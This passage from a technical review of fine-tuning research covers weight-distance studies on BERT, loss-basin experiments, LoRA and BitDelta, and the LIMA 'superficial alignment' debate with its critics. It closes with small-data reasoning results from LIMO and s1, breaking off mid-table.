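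The argument also depends on a link between images and labels. In Hinton's example of dog photographs, the dog's position, size, shape and colour explain most of the pattern in the pixels, and some of these properties also predict the label. A network that has learned to represent these properties from unlabelled images has already learned most of what it needs to classify them. The lecture course by Hinton and colleagues includes a case where this fails, in which the label records whether the top left pixel matches the bottom right one. That label depends on the pixels themselves and not on the object in the picture, so learning about objects would be of little use.

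Fine-tuning then only has to place the boundaries between classes. In *Learning multiple layers of representation* (2007), Hinton wrote that labels serve "only for perturbing features, not for creating them". In his lectures, he made the same point about the Montreal filters, where tiny changes greatly improve classification.

In Hinton's experiments, three pretrained networks had an average test error of 1.12%, while the same kind of network trained from random weights had an error of 2.27%. Pretraining roughly halved the error, but the network without it still got nearly 98% of new digits right using features it had learned from the labels alone. So the labels contain enough information to create useful features, though not the best ones.

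The number of bits in the labels also does not limit how far the weights move. Anyone with the same images and pretrained weights needs only the labels to rerun the fine-tuning, so the weight change adds at most 199,000 bits of information. But a large change, such as doubling every weight, can take few bits to describe. The same limit applied to the network trained from random weights, even though it had to learn its features from scratch.

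It is less clear how the argument applies to the network in the Montreal filter pictures. The labels on its 7.5 million training images nominally carry up to 25 million bits, or about nine bits for each of its 2.8 million weights, so label information no longer looks scarce. But InfiniteMNIST images are distorted copies of MNIST digits and keep the original labels. Anyone who knew how the copies were made could work out every label from the labels of the originals, which carry at most about 199,000 bits. An experiment with millions of independently labelled images would have separated a shortage of label information from the other reasons for weights to stay near their starting point.

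Scarce labels cannot be the only reason why the starting point matters, because it also matters for deep autoencoders, which are trained without labels. These networks squeeze an image through a small central layer and then rebuild it, so the target in fine-tuning is the whole image. Hinton and Salakhutdinov (2006) report in *Reducing the Dimensionality of Data with Neural Networks* that gradient descent works well on them only if the initial weights are close to a good solution. Erhan and colleagues note that pretraining greatly lowers both the training error and the test error of these networks, which suggests that it helps optimisation.

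### What changed after 2010

Several conditions behind both explanations soon no longer held. Researchers replaced the sigmoid in hidden layers with the rectified linear unit, max(0, z), whose slope is 1 for every positive z. They also learned to scale random starting weights so that signals neither shrink toward zero nor grow too large as they pass through the layers. Deep networks then trained well from random weights, and the layer-by-layer pretraining of the 2000s became unnecessary for many tasks with large labelled datasets.

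The best-known example is the network from Hinton's own laboratory that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. It had about 60 million weights, which started from random values. It learned from 1.2 million photographs with labels from 1,000 categories. Those labels contain at most 12 million bits, or 0.2 bits per weight, which is not much more than the 0.12 of the digit network, yet they were enough for the network to learn excellent features. A network with fewer label bits than weights therefore does not necessarily need unsupervised pretraining.

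Transformers, the networks behind current language models, differ even more from the Montreal networks. Their feed-forward layers use functions that keep rising for large positive inputs, so larger weights do not flatten the response as they do with a sigmoid. Each layer also adds its output to its input, which gives the gradient a direct route through the network, and normalisation steps limit the size of the signals. Some parts can still saturate, such as the step that turns attention scores into proportions, but the group's explanation, that larger weights push sigmoids into their flat regions and trap the network, does not apply to transformers as described. If fine-tuning moves a transformer's weights only a short way, a small learning rate, a short training run or a shrinking gradient could explain this without any barrier.

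## Weight distance, shared basins and low-rank updates in language models

After BERT appeared in 2018, researchers measured how much fine-tuning changes a network's weights, which the Montreal group had judged by eye. BERT is a transformer from Google that learns to fill in masked words during pretraining. To adapt it to a task, one adds a small output layer and trains the whole network on labelled examples, much as the Montreal group did with its digit networks.

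Radiya-Dixit and Wang (2020), in *How fine can fine-tuning be?*, compared the weights of a 109-million-parameter BERT model before and after fine-tuning on eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. They measured the change with L1 distance, which uses the absolute size of each weight's change instead of its square, and angular distance, which depends only on the angle between the two weight vectors. Angular distance is 0.5 when the vectors are at right angles, as unrelated vectors nearly always are in a space of many dimensions.

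Fine-tuning moved the attention matrices by an L1 distance of 0.1 to 3.3, compared with 16.7 or 20.0 between two independent random starts. The angular distance was 0.001 to 0.027, compared with 0.5 for the random starts. If these angular distances are fractions of 180 degrees, as is usual, the largest change was about 4.9 degrees. For weight vectors of equal length, the relative weight distance was then about 0.3% to 8.5%.

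By this measure, BERT's weights stayed close to where they started. But comparison with two random initializations is a weak test, because they have nothing in common. The distance could also be short for reasons that have little to do with what the network learned.

### How far the training settings let the weights move

Fine-tuning moved the weights least on RTE, a small dataset that took 234 updates, and most on MNLI, which took 36,816. In both tasks the network judges whether one sentence follows from another. Across the eight tasks, the distance from the pretrained weights grew roughly as the square root of the number of updates.

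The distance covered by a random walk also grows with the square root of the number of steps. If n steps of length s all point in one direction, they cover a distance of ns, but if their directions are unrelated, their squared lengths add up and the distance is only s√n. The square root therefore suggests that much of the movement was back and forth. The evidence is loose, because each point on the curve is a different task, and tasks differ in more than their number of updates.

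The standard recipe for fine-tuning BERT uses an optimiser called Adam, which changes each weight by

θᵢ ← θᵢ − η mᵢ/√vᵢ

Here mᵢ is a running average of the weight's recent gradients and vᵢ is a running average of their squares. The ratio usually lies between −1 and 1, so one update rarely moves a weight by more than the learning rate η, whatever the size of the gradient. A shrinking gradient therefore matters less here, though it may have kept the digit networks near their starting points.

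Radiya-Dixit and Wang used a learning rate of 0.00002, so the 234 updates on RTE could move a weight by at most about 0.005, even if they all went in the same direction. The random starting weights in their comparison were typically about 0.02 in size. If the pretrained weights were similar in size, the learning rate and number of updates were enough to keep the RTE network fairly close to its starting point.

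On MNLI the same limit is 0.74, far larger than the weights. A random walk of 36,816 updates would move each weight by about 0.004, roughly a fifth of the typical weight's size, and the measured distance was less than half that distance. So even on the largest task, no barrier is needed to explain the short distances. Separating the effect of the settings from that of the pretrained weights would require varying the learning rate on a single task.

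Model size also seems to matter. *SPDF* (2023) reports angular distances for two GPT models fine-tuned to turn structured data into sentences. The weights of GPT-3 XL moved less than those of GPT-2 Small, which is about a tenth the size. The paper's explanation is that the larger model had learned better representations and so needed less adjustment. A lower learning rate for the larger model would also have shortened the distance.

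### What happens when the small change is undone

Hao, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Understanding the Effectiveness of BERT*, tested how much the change mattered by fine-tuning a larger BERT, with 345 million weights in 24 layers, and then returning one third of the layers to their pretrained values. Besides the two inference tasks, they used SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive, and MRPC, which asks whether two sentences are paraphrases.

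| Task | Fine-tuned accuracy | Lowest 8 layers reset | Middle 8 reset | Top 8 reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 86.5% | 86.7% | 84.7% | 32.9% |
| RTE | 75.5% | 73.3% | 70.0% | 47.3% |
| SST-2 | 94.0% | 93.7% | 93.1% | 59.3% |
| MRPC | 90.2% | 88.0% | 80.2% | 78.2% |

MNLI has three possible answers, so 32.9% is no better than guessing. Resetting the lowest layers reduced accuracy only slightly, which fits the Montreal researchers' impression that fine-tuning changed the first layer least. The test may exaggerate the role of the top layers, because the output layer had adapted to their fine-tuned values, and resetting them changed its inputs. Even so, the network could not do the task without a change that moved the weights only a short distance.

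Radiya-Dixit and Wang also froze BERT's pretrained layers and trained only the output layer, an experiment missing from the Montreal papers. On MRPC, the classifier labeled every sentence pair a paraphrase. They do not report trying a higher learning rate, which might have helped. With their settings, BERT's pretrained features were not enough until fine-tuning had adjusted the layers that compute them.

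In a further experiment, they either kept each pretrained weight at its original value or set it to zero, and trained only that choice. Zeroing 1.3% of the weights was enough for MRPC, with a score of 91.3 against 90.7 for ordinary fine-tuning. MNLI needed 12.9% and lost about three percentage points of accuracy. Many of the successful networks were far from the pretrained weights by L1 distance, so a network can learn the task without staying as close to those weights as ordinary fine-tuning does.

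The same method failed on MRPC when applied to shuffled pretrained weights. Shuffling keeps the sizes of the weights but destroys their arrangement, so the method depends on structure from pretraining. This repeats in a transformer the Montreal result with weights resampled from histograms.

### Testing for a shared basin

Hao and colleagues also measured the loss along the line from the pretrained weights to the fine-tuned ones and beyond:

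f(α) = L(θ0 + αΔθ), for α from −4 to 4

The network has its pretrained weights at α = 0 and its fine-tuned weights at α = 1. The loss tended to fall steadily between the two. It changed less smoothly along the path from random weights to a trained network, and that path ended in a narrower minimum.

The width of the valleys is hard to judge from Hao and colleagues' two-dimensional plots, because the unit on the axes is the length of each run's own weight change. If fine-tuning moves the weights a tenth as far as training from random weights, a valley that looks equally wide is actually only a tenth as wide. Hao and colleagues rescaled the axes for their one-dimensional curves, and the fine-tuned valleys still looked flatter.

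A smooth path from start to finish does not show whether separate runs end in the same basin. That takes two runs from the same pretrained weights, the experiment that would have settled the question for the digit networks. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* carried it out with image networks pretrained on ImageNet photographs. From two fine-tuned networks with weights θ₁ and θ₂, it builds a series of intermediate networks:

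θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂, for λ from 0 to 1

If accuracy drops sharply somewhere along the way, there is a barrier.

Averaging the weights of two good networks can produce a bad one. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute the absolute value of x as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), with input weights 1 and −1. Swapping the units changes the weights to −1 and 1 but leaves the function the same. Averaging the two networks makes both input weights 0, so the output is 0 for every x.

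In the image experiments, there was generally no barrier between fine-tuned networks, and some mixtures of their weights performed slightly better than either network. Networks trained from random weights had clear barriers between them, even when they started from the same random weights. The table below gives the distances between the networks. Its last column is calculated from the first two, assuming both fine-tuned runs moved equally far.

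| Images in the new task | Pretrained to fine-tuned | Between two fine-tuned runs | Between two runs from random weights | Cosine between the two weight changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 165 | 193 | 815 | 0.31 |
| Clip art | 157 | 178 | 822 | 0.36 |
| Quick drawings | 195 | 219 | 777 | 0.37 |
| Chest x-rays | 237 | 200 | 255 | 0.64 |

A cosine of 1 would mean that both runs moved in the same direction, and 0 that their directions were unrelated. The two runs moved partly in a shared direction and partly in separate ones. On x-rays, the runs from random weights ended almost as close together as the fine-tuned ones but still had a barrier between them. A short distance alone therefore does not explain why fine-tuned networks share a basin.

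Fine-tuning on x-rays kept the network in the same basin but, by one measure, almost completely changed its top-level features. The paper compares features with centred kernel alignment, a score that is 1 when two layers represent a set of images in the same way, up to a rotation and rescaling. Between the pretrained and fine-tuned networks, the score was 0.62 in the first layer but only 0.05 in the last group of layers, where two networks trained from random weights scored 0.04.

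Fine-tuned language models may not even share a basin. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) applied the test to sentence inference, paraphrase and grammatical acceptability, and found that fine-tuning one pretrained model could lead to any of a small set of basins. Networks in the same basin tended to handle unfamiliar kinds of sentence in the same way. Reordering the units did not put networks from different basins into the same one, so the barriers were probably not like the one in the absolute-value example.

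Some fine-tuning runs end in a worse region of the loss surface. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) plotted the loss on the plane through the pretrained weights and the final weights of a successful run and a failed one. The failed run had ended in a separate valley with a higher training loss. These results fit the Montreal prior over basins if pretraining gives high probability to a few basins rather than one, but for BERT the starting weights did not determine the outcome on their own.

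### How many directions fine-tuning needs

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked how many numbers fine-tuning has to adjust. They restricted the weights to

θ = θ0 + Pz

where z is a list of d numbers that starts at zero and P is a fixed random projection that spreads them over all the weights. Training adjusts only z. The researchers looked for the smallest d that reached 90% of the score of full fine-tuning. This is an upper estimate of the task's intrinsic dimension, because a better choice of P might need fewer numbers.

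RoBERTa-Large, a 355-million-weight successor to BERT, needed 207 numbers for MRPC and 774 for QQP, a set of question pairs with about a hundred times as many training examples. The smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608 for MRPC and 8,030 for QQP. These figures come from a version of the method in which some of the numbers set the size of the change in each layer.

Because the directions are random, there must be a vast number of weight settings that do the task. In three dimensions, a random line through a point will almost certainly miss another line, but a random plane through the point will usually cross it. Similarly, a random slice with 207 dimensions can be expected to meet the set of good weights only if that set extends in all but about 207 of the 355 million dimensions.

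The 90% threshold is more lenient than it sounds. The classifier that always answered "paraphrase" had an F1 score of 81.2 on MRPC, which implies that about 68% of the test pairs are paraphrases and that its accuracy is therefore about 68%. If full fine-tuning reaches 90% accuracy, the threshold is 81%, so a model can meet it with only about 60% of full fine-tuning's improvement over that classifier.

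Aghajanyan and colleagues then pretrained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch and repeated the measurement every 10,000 updates. The number of dimensions fell on all six tasks as pretraining went on, although pretraining never used the tasks' labels. This is more direct evidence than weight distance that a model learns some of what a task requires before fine-tuning. But the number of dimensions, like the count of label bits, doesn't limit how far the weights move.

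### LoRA: a small number of trained values

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, turned the idea into a practical training method. They freeze a pretrained matrix W and learn a change

ΔW = BA

In the earlier example of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and rank 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, which gives the 65,536 trained numbers. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the pretrained network.

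"LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models" matched full fine-tuning of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, by training only 4.7 million numbers. Accuracy at turning questions into database queries was 73.4%, against 73.8% for full fine-tuning, a gap within the usual variation between runs. On MNLI it was 91.7%, against 89.5%. Rank-1 updates to two kinds of attention matrix did about as well as rank-64 updates, although the matrices have a full rank of 12,288.

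In one of GPT-3's attention matrices, the lower-rank update moved the weights farther. The original matrix had a length of 61.95. The rank-4 change had a length of 6.91, or 11% of the original, and the rank-64 change had a length of 3.57, or 6%.

Hu and colleagues also measured how much of the pretrained matrix lay in the directions used by the change. In the four directions of the rank-4 change, the pretrained matrix had a length of 0.32, and the change was about 22 times as large. The same change was 11% as large as the whole pretrained matrix. Relative weight distance averages over thousands of directions, so it can be small even when the weights change greatly in a few of them.

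Those directions were already present in the pretrained matrix but weak, and LoRA had amplified them. For comparison, the pretrained matrix had a length of 0.02 in four random directions and 21.67 in its own four strongest. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (2024) likewise found that LoRA updates overlapped with the dominant pretrained direction more than random updates of the same rank did. When the experimenters added random matrices to the weights instead, the loss rose abruptly above a certain length, whatever the rank, whereas rank did make a difference for trained updates.

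Hu and colleagues did not expect a small rank to work for every task. For example, they said retraining the whole model could do better on a task in a different language from the pretraining data.

### Full fine-tuning makes a different change

LoRA's success shows that a low-rank change to the weights can be enough, but not that full fine-tuning makes a low-rank change. In *BitDelta*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compared the weights of Llama 2-7B, a base model from Meta, with those of Vicuna, a chat model made from it by full fine-tuning. The change in a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix was fairly high-rank, meaning that a few directions did not account for most of it.

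They also took Meta's chat version of Llama 2-7B and replaced the weight change from fine-tuning with its best low-rank approximation. BitDelta, their alternative, keeps only the sign of each weight's change, plus one shared size for each matrix. A short calibration then adjusts the compressed model to match the outputs of the uncompressed chat model. The table shows scores on GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems. The sizes are for one such matrix, and the low-rank versions use 16 bits for each number.

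| Version of the change | Bits per matrix | Score before calibration | Score after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 13.6% | – |
| Complete change (chat model) | 268 million | 22.7% | – |
| Rank 16 | 2.1 million | 7.1% | 5.1% |
| Rank 128 | 16.8 million | 17.8% | 11.8% |
| BitDelta | 16.8 million | 18.3% | 20.2% |

The rank-128 version and BitDelta take the same space. They did about equally well on this test before calibration, but BitDelta was clearly better after it. The rank-16 version scored below the base model, so applying only part of the change gave a worse result than applying none of it.

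A low-rank change might still be enough to turn Llama 2 into a chat model. When the rank is limited during training, the remaining directions can adjust to make up for the missing ones, which they can't do when the rank is reduced afterward. The rank of Δθ therefore depends on the training method as well as the task.

Models that score equally on the new task can also differ in their other abilities. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) trained models on programming or mathematics and then tested their earlier abilities. After 20 billion tokens of code, full fine-tuning scored 0.545 on those earlier abilities and rank-256 LoRA scored 0.617. After training on mathematics, the two methods' scores were nearly equal.

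*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA generally forgot less than full fine-tuning even when both fitted the new task equally well, which suggests that LoRA does not forget less simply because it learns less. However, LoRA models trained at high learning rates forgot more than fully fine-tuned ones. The high learning rates produced many "intruder dimensions", strong new directions in the weight matrices that are nearly at right angles to the pretrained ones. How much fine-tuning alters a pretrained model thus depends partly on the training method, even when performance on the target task is the same.

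*LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) examined when LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning. LoRA kept up on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets when applied to every layer, but fell behind when a dataset held more information than the low-rank matrices could store. Adapting only the attention matrices, as Hu and colleagues had done, gave worse results.

### One bit per weight

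In symbols, BitDelta replaces the change Δ in each matrix with

Δ̂ = a · sign(Δ)

where a starts as the average absolute change in that matrix. Calibration adjusts only these averages, using 800 short samples of web text. Across 17 fine-tuned models, Liu and colleagues found little loss of performance. The chat version of Llama 2-70B even scored 48.8% on GSM8K with the compressed change, compared with 47.6% for the original.

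If the individual changes follow a bell curve centered on zero, compressing each to its sign times their average size leaves an error of √(1 − 2/π), or about 60%, of the length of the original change. This large error did little damage, presumably because most of it pointed in directions that hardly affect the outputs.

The overall size of the compressed change still matters. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) altered BitDelta's average and found that even slight shifts could sharply reduce performance. The model tolerated errors in individual weights far better than a consistent error in the same direction as the change.

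Liu and colleagues took the compression as a sign that fine-tuning adds little information. Vergara-Browne and colleagues think the compressed size is far too high an estimate of that information, because the training data take up much less space. Their comparison is cautious, since it sets their largest dataset, the one for GSM8K, against their smallest model, SmolLM3. They infer from these sizes that one-bit changes would not be among the shortest ways to adapt a model.

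The number of bits per weight is also an awkward measure of what a model learned, because the total number of bits grows with the size of the model. If someone fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model and a 70-billion-weight model on the same thousand examples, BitDelta would need about ten times as many bits for the larger one.

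## A thousand examples: the LIMA experiment and its critics

The superficial alignment hypothesis came from the observation that a language model needs little further training to become a useful assistant. OpenAI had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier.

In January 2022 OpenAI announced InstructGPT, a family of models made by fine-tuning GPT-3 on answers written by hired labellers and then applying reinforcement learning from human feedback. The labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), one way to think of this training is that it "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to reach with prompts alone. The post's argument is that the extra training used less than 2% of the computing work and data of pretraining,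 so it could teach the model little that was new. This argument concerns the total amount learned, and the post reports no test of which abilities GPT-3 had beforehand.

Zhou and colleagues named and defined the superficial alignment hypothesis in 2023. They wrote that a model gets its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely" from pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" in conversations with people. By alignment they meant instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. A base model can write forum quarrels and exam papers as well as helpful answers, because text on the web includes all of these. On this view, alignment training makes the helpful answer the default.

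The paper gives no rule for telling a format from a capability, a gap that Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to close in 2026. It does predict that, if the hypothesis is correct, a rather small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant. Such a result would fit the hypothesis without proving it, because a large model might also learn something new from a few examples.

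### How LIMA was made

LIMA, short for "Less Is More for Alignment", is the 65-billion-weight version of Meta's base model LLaMa, fine-tuned on exactly 1,000 prompts with responses.

| Source | Examples | Average response, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow articles | 200 | 1,811 |
| Reddit writing prompts | 150 | 274 |
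| Super-Natural Instructions, a set of language tasks | 50 | 92 |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 |

The how-to articles are so long that they make up nearly half of the 750,000 tokens. The researchers wanted varied prompts but responses in a uniform style. For example, they took only highly rated Stack Exchange answers of moderate length and dropped those written in the first person. When they wrote answers themselves, they usually acknowledged the question first, because early trials had shown that this consistent format helped.

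Training ran for 15 passes through the data, in batches of 32. The researchers then chose a version from between the fifth and tenth passes by hand, using 50 separate prompts. They could not rely on perplexity, the usual automatic measure (the exponential of the average loss per token), because it rose on held-out Stack Exchange text during training, normally a sign of overfitting, even as the responses improved.

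Zhou and colleagues measured data and preferences and made no claim about how far LIMA's weights moved, but their training settings imply a rough limit. They used a variant of Adam with a learning rate that fell from 0.00001 to 0.000001 over 15 passes. By the tenth pass, the model had received about 313 updates at an average learning rate of 0.000007, so a weight could have moved by about 0.002 at most. This small limit applied whether the model was learning a format or a new skill.

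### What the judges preferred

The test had 300 prompts. A second group of researchers wrote 230 of them, and 70 came from Reddit. The two groups had been in contact beforehand, and the researchers acknowledge that some shared assumptions show in the data. Crowd workers compared a response from LIMA with one from another model and picked the better one or called it a tie. GPT-4 judged the same pairs and agreed with the crowd workers about as often as they agreed with each other.

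Judges rated LIMA's response as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. These figures include ties, so the judges preferred GPT-4 in the other 57% of cases. These rivals also had different base models from LIMA, so the cleanest comparison is with a version of LLaMa 65B, LIMA's own base model, fine-tuned on the 52,000 examples in the Alpaca dataset. The judges tended to prefer LIMA, which was fine-tuned on about a fiftieth as many examples.

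The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's responses themselves. They rated half excellent and found that six failed to do what the prompt asked. Most of the 50 prompts resembled a training example. Of 20 responses to prompts that did not, four failed.

LIMA's training set contained no conversations with more than one exchange, and in ten live chats the model failed on 15 of 42 turns. A new version, trained with 30 dialogues added, failed on 1 of 46. The share of turns rated excellent rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty dialogues seem too few to teach a model how conversation works, so this is some of the paper's better evidence that the pretrained model already had the ability.

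The safety result is weaker. The training set had 13 examples in which the assistant partly or fully refused a harmful request. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It did worst when the intent was implicit. For example, when a user wanted to drug a neighbour's barking dog without leaving a trace, LIMA offered advice on doses. The paper reports no results for a version trained without the 13 examples, so their effect is unknown.

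### Diversity, quality and quantity

To find out which properties of the data mattered, the researchers fine-tuned a smaller LLaMa with 7 billion weights on different datasets. ChatGPT graded the responses for helpfulness from 1 to 6.

Training on 2,000 examples from Stack Exchange, where the questions are varied, gave better results than training on 2,000 from wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question. The researchers note that the two sites also differ in other ways. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the grade by half a point, but using up to sixteen times as many filtered examples did not improve it.

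That plateau is the paper's strongest evidence that a few examples are enough, but it depends heavily on the grading. The instructions given to ChatGPT reserved the top grade for answers that were easy to read because they used headings, bullet points or numbered lists. None of the six grade descriptions mentioned whether the answer was correct. A model's score could therefore stop rising once it had learned the layout, even if its content was still improving.

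Zhou and colleagues also did not compare LIMA with a well-prompted LLaMa, its base model. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2025) later found that prompting could bring a base model's responses very close to those of aligned models.

### Style without ability

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, gave reason to doubt how much preference judgements can show. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, about 200 times as much text as LIMA was trained on. Most of this output came from conversations users had posted online.

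Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of general knowledge, programming and factual questions, the models did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes did worse. Fine-tuning had taught them ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMa also used one 13% of the time and the fine-tuned model 81%, compared with 83% for a second sample from ChatGPT itself. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%.

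The researchers also made a narrow dataset of 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers, modelled on a benchmark called Natural Questions. The table gives scores on that benchmark, where ChatGPT scored 31.

| LLaMa model | Before fine-tuning | After broad ChatGPT data | After narrow factual data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| 13 billion weights | 20 | 15 | 27 |

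Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model's abilities come mainly from pretraining and that fine-tuning mostly trains it to retrieve knowledge it already has. This agrees with the hypothesis, and the table may support it more strongly than they say. The benchmark counts an answer only if it matches the reference exactly, so a model trained to answer in paragraphs can score lower even if its knowledge is unchanged. The narrow data taught the model to answer in a few words, and the training questions were not the test questions, so some of the gain probably also came from format.

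However, the same experiment weakens LIMA's evidence. If crowd workers rate a model highly for sounding like ChatGPT, LIMA's success with similar judges does not show that it had ChatGPT's abilities.

### Scores that keep rising

The most direct challenge to the idea that a thousand examples are enough came from *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, by Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024). They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on increasing numbers of examples, then evaluated them on tests with right answers instead of by preferences. The tasks were school mathematics, programming, following detailed instructions, and "multihop" questions, which require using one fact to find the next.

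They found that scores followed a power law:

P = aD^(1/b)

Here P is the score in per cent, D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. Doubling the data multiplies the score by 2^(1/b), so a large b means more data helps little. The table uses their constants for the Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights.

| Task | b | Fitted score, 100 examples | Fitted score, full dataset | Relative gain per doubling |
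|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7.66 | 36% | 62% (7,500 examples) | 9.5% |
| Multihop questions | 7.77 | 21% | 32% (2,700) | 9.3% |
| Instructions, Conifer data | 11.90 | 46% | 64% (5,000) | 6.0% |
| Instructions, Dolly data | 21.12 | 38% | 49% (15,000) | 3.3% |
| Programming | 23.43 | 33% | 40% (10,000) | 3.0% |

In mathematics, the model still had much room to improve after 100 examples and even after 1,000, when it scored 46.5%. In programming, a hundredfold increase in data added only about seven points. The curves describe little beyond the range tested, since the one for mathematics would pass 100% at roughly 280,000 examples.

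Raghavendra and colleagues also fine-tuned the same Llama 3 model on LIMA's own dataset. The resulting model scored 14.7% in mathematics, compared with 46.5% for the model trained on 1,000 mathematics problems. But when GPT-4o judged the two models' responses to the test problems, using LIMA's instructions for judges, it preferred the LIMA-trained model 84.4% of the time and the more accurate one 0.24% of the time. On multihop questions, GPT-4o favoured the more accurate model. The preferences of a judge that can favour wrong answers this strongly are poor evidence that a small dataset can achieve everything fine-tuning can.

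To find out what improved with more data, the researchers had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling. They infer that a model's capabilities are "not entirely learned during pretraining". Their statistical support is thin. Across training levels, reasoning errors correlated closely with total mistakes (r² of 0.98 in mathematics), but a wrong mathematics answer nearly always contains a reasoning error, and formatting errors correlated with the total almost as well (0.93).

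A larger problem is what counts as a capability. Raghavendra and colleagues tested the base models without worked examples in the prompt and did not measure how often these models would solve a problem over many attempts, so fine-tuning may have made them reliably solve problems they could already solve sometimes. The results refute the claim that a small dataset brings out everything a model can do, but leave open whether the later gains are new abilities. Raghavendra and colleagues also tested a stricter version of the hypothesis, in which all of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, whereas Zhou and colleagues had written "almost entirely".

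*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolated the superficial part of alignment and compared models that had only this part with fully aligned ones. The superficial part accounted for much of the change, especially in safety and in avoiding toxic language, but not on tasks that needed reasoning or an understanding of context.

### Teaching new facts

The claim about knowledge is easier to test than the claim about abilities, because researchers can check beforehand whether a model knows a fact. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) did this with PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked it each factual question with ten different prompts, and took its most probable answer and 16 random samples for each prompt. They called a fact unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, which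 was the case for 36% of the facts in their dataset.

They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the known facts much faster than the unknown ones. After five to ten passes, when it did best on held-out questions, it had learned most of the known facts in the training set but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had learned them all, so fine-tuning can put new facts into a model.

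But it did so at a cost. Accuracy on test questions, which covered other facts, fitted a simple formula:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

where k and u are the known and unknown facts learned so far, each as a share of the training set. In the extreme case, Gekhman and colleagues trained only on unknown facts for 50 passes. On questions that the base model had always got right with its most probable answer, accuracy fell to 55.8%. It had been 95.6% at the point where they would normally have stopped. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that did not occur in the training data. They suspect that the model had learned a general habit of giving answers with no basis in what it knew.

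These results support the part of the hypothesis about knowledge, at least for one model and short factual answers. Gekhman and colleagues disagree with the part about format. The model scored 40.5% on the full test after training on facts it already knew perfectly, and 43.6% after training on facts it got right only some of the time. Both datasets had the same size and question-and-answer format, so the difference must come from the choice of facts. Fine-tuning had therefore affected how well the model could use knowledge it already had, which is more than style.

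Raghavendra and colleagues were more optimistic about new facts. They collected 100 news events from after the Llama 3 model's training data ended, and wrote a direct question and a multihop question about each. One version of the model had first practised multihop reasoning on older facts. Training on the news raised its score on the multihop questions from 27% to 55%, and raised the plain base model's score from 12% to 37%. The researchers took the practised model's higher final score as a sign that practice had helped it absorb new knowledge, but the two gains were almost the same, at 28 and 25 points. Practice made a clearer difference when the researchers put the news in the prompt instead. The practised model then gained 44 points and the base model 22, but this was an improvement in using information that the weights did not have to store.

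### Reasoning from a thousand examples

In early 2025 two groups extended the small-data result to competition mathematics, where a thousand examples had seemed far too few. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 817 problems with long, detailed solutions. The model scored 57.1% on AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, and 94.8% on MATH, an easier collection of competition problems. Earlier models fine-tuned on about a hundred times as many examples had scored 6.5% and 59.2%.

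The *LIMO* hypothesis is a conditional version of LIMA's, in which a few examples can bring out complex reasoning if pretraining has covered the subject thoroughly, the examples show the steps in detail, and the model has room to write long solutions. Ye and colleagues think this became possible only recently. Llama 2's entire training text came to 1.8 trillion tokens, while Llama 3 used 3.7 trillion for mathematical reasoning alone.

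In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training. They chose 1,000 questions from a pool of 59,000 and fine-tuned the model on solutions written by Google's Gemini. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 processors. They also used "budget forcing", which means adding the word "Wait" to the model's text when it would have stopped, so that it keeps working. The last row of the table shows a model from the company DeepSeek, fine-tuned on 800,000 examples.

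| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | – | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1 without budget forcing | 1,000 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
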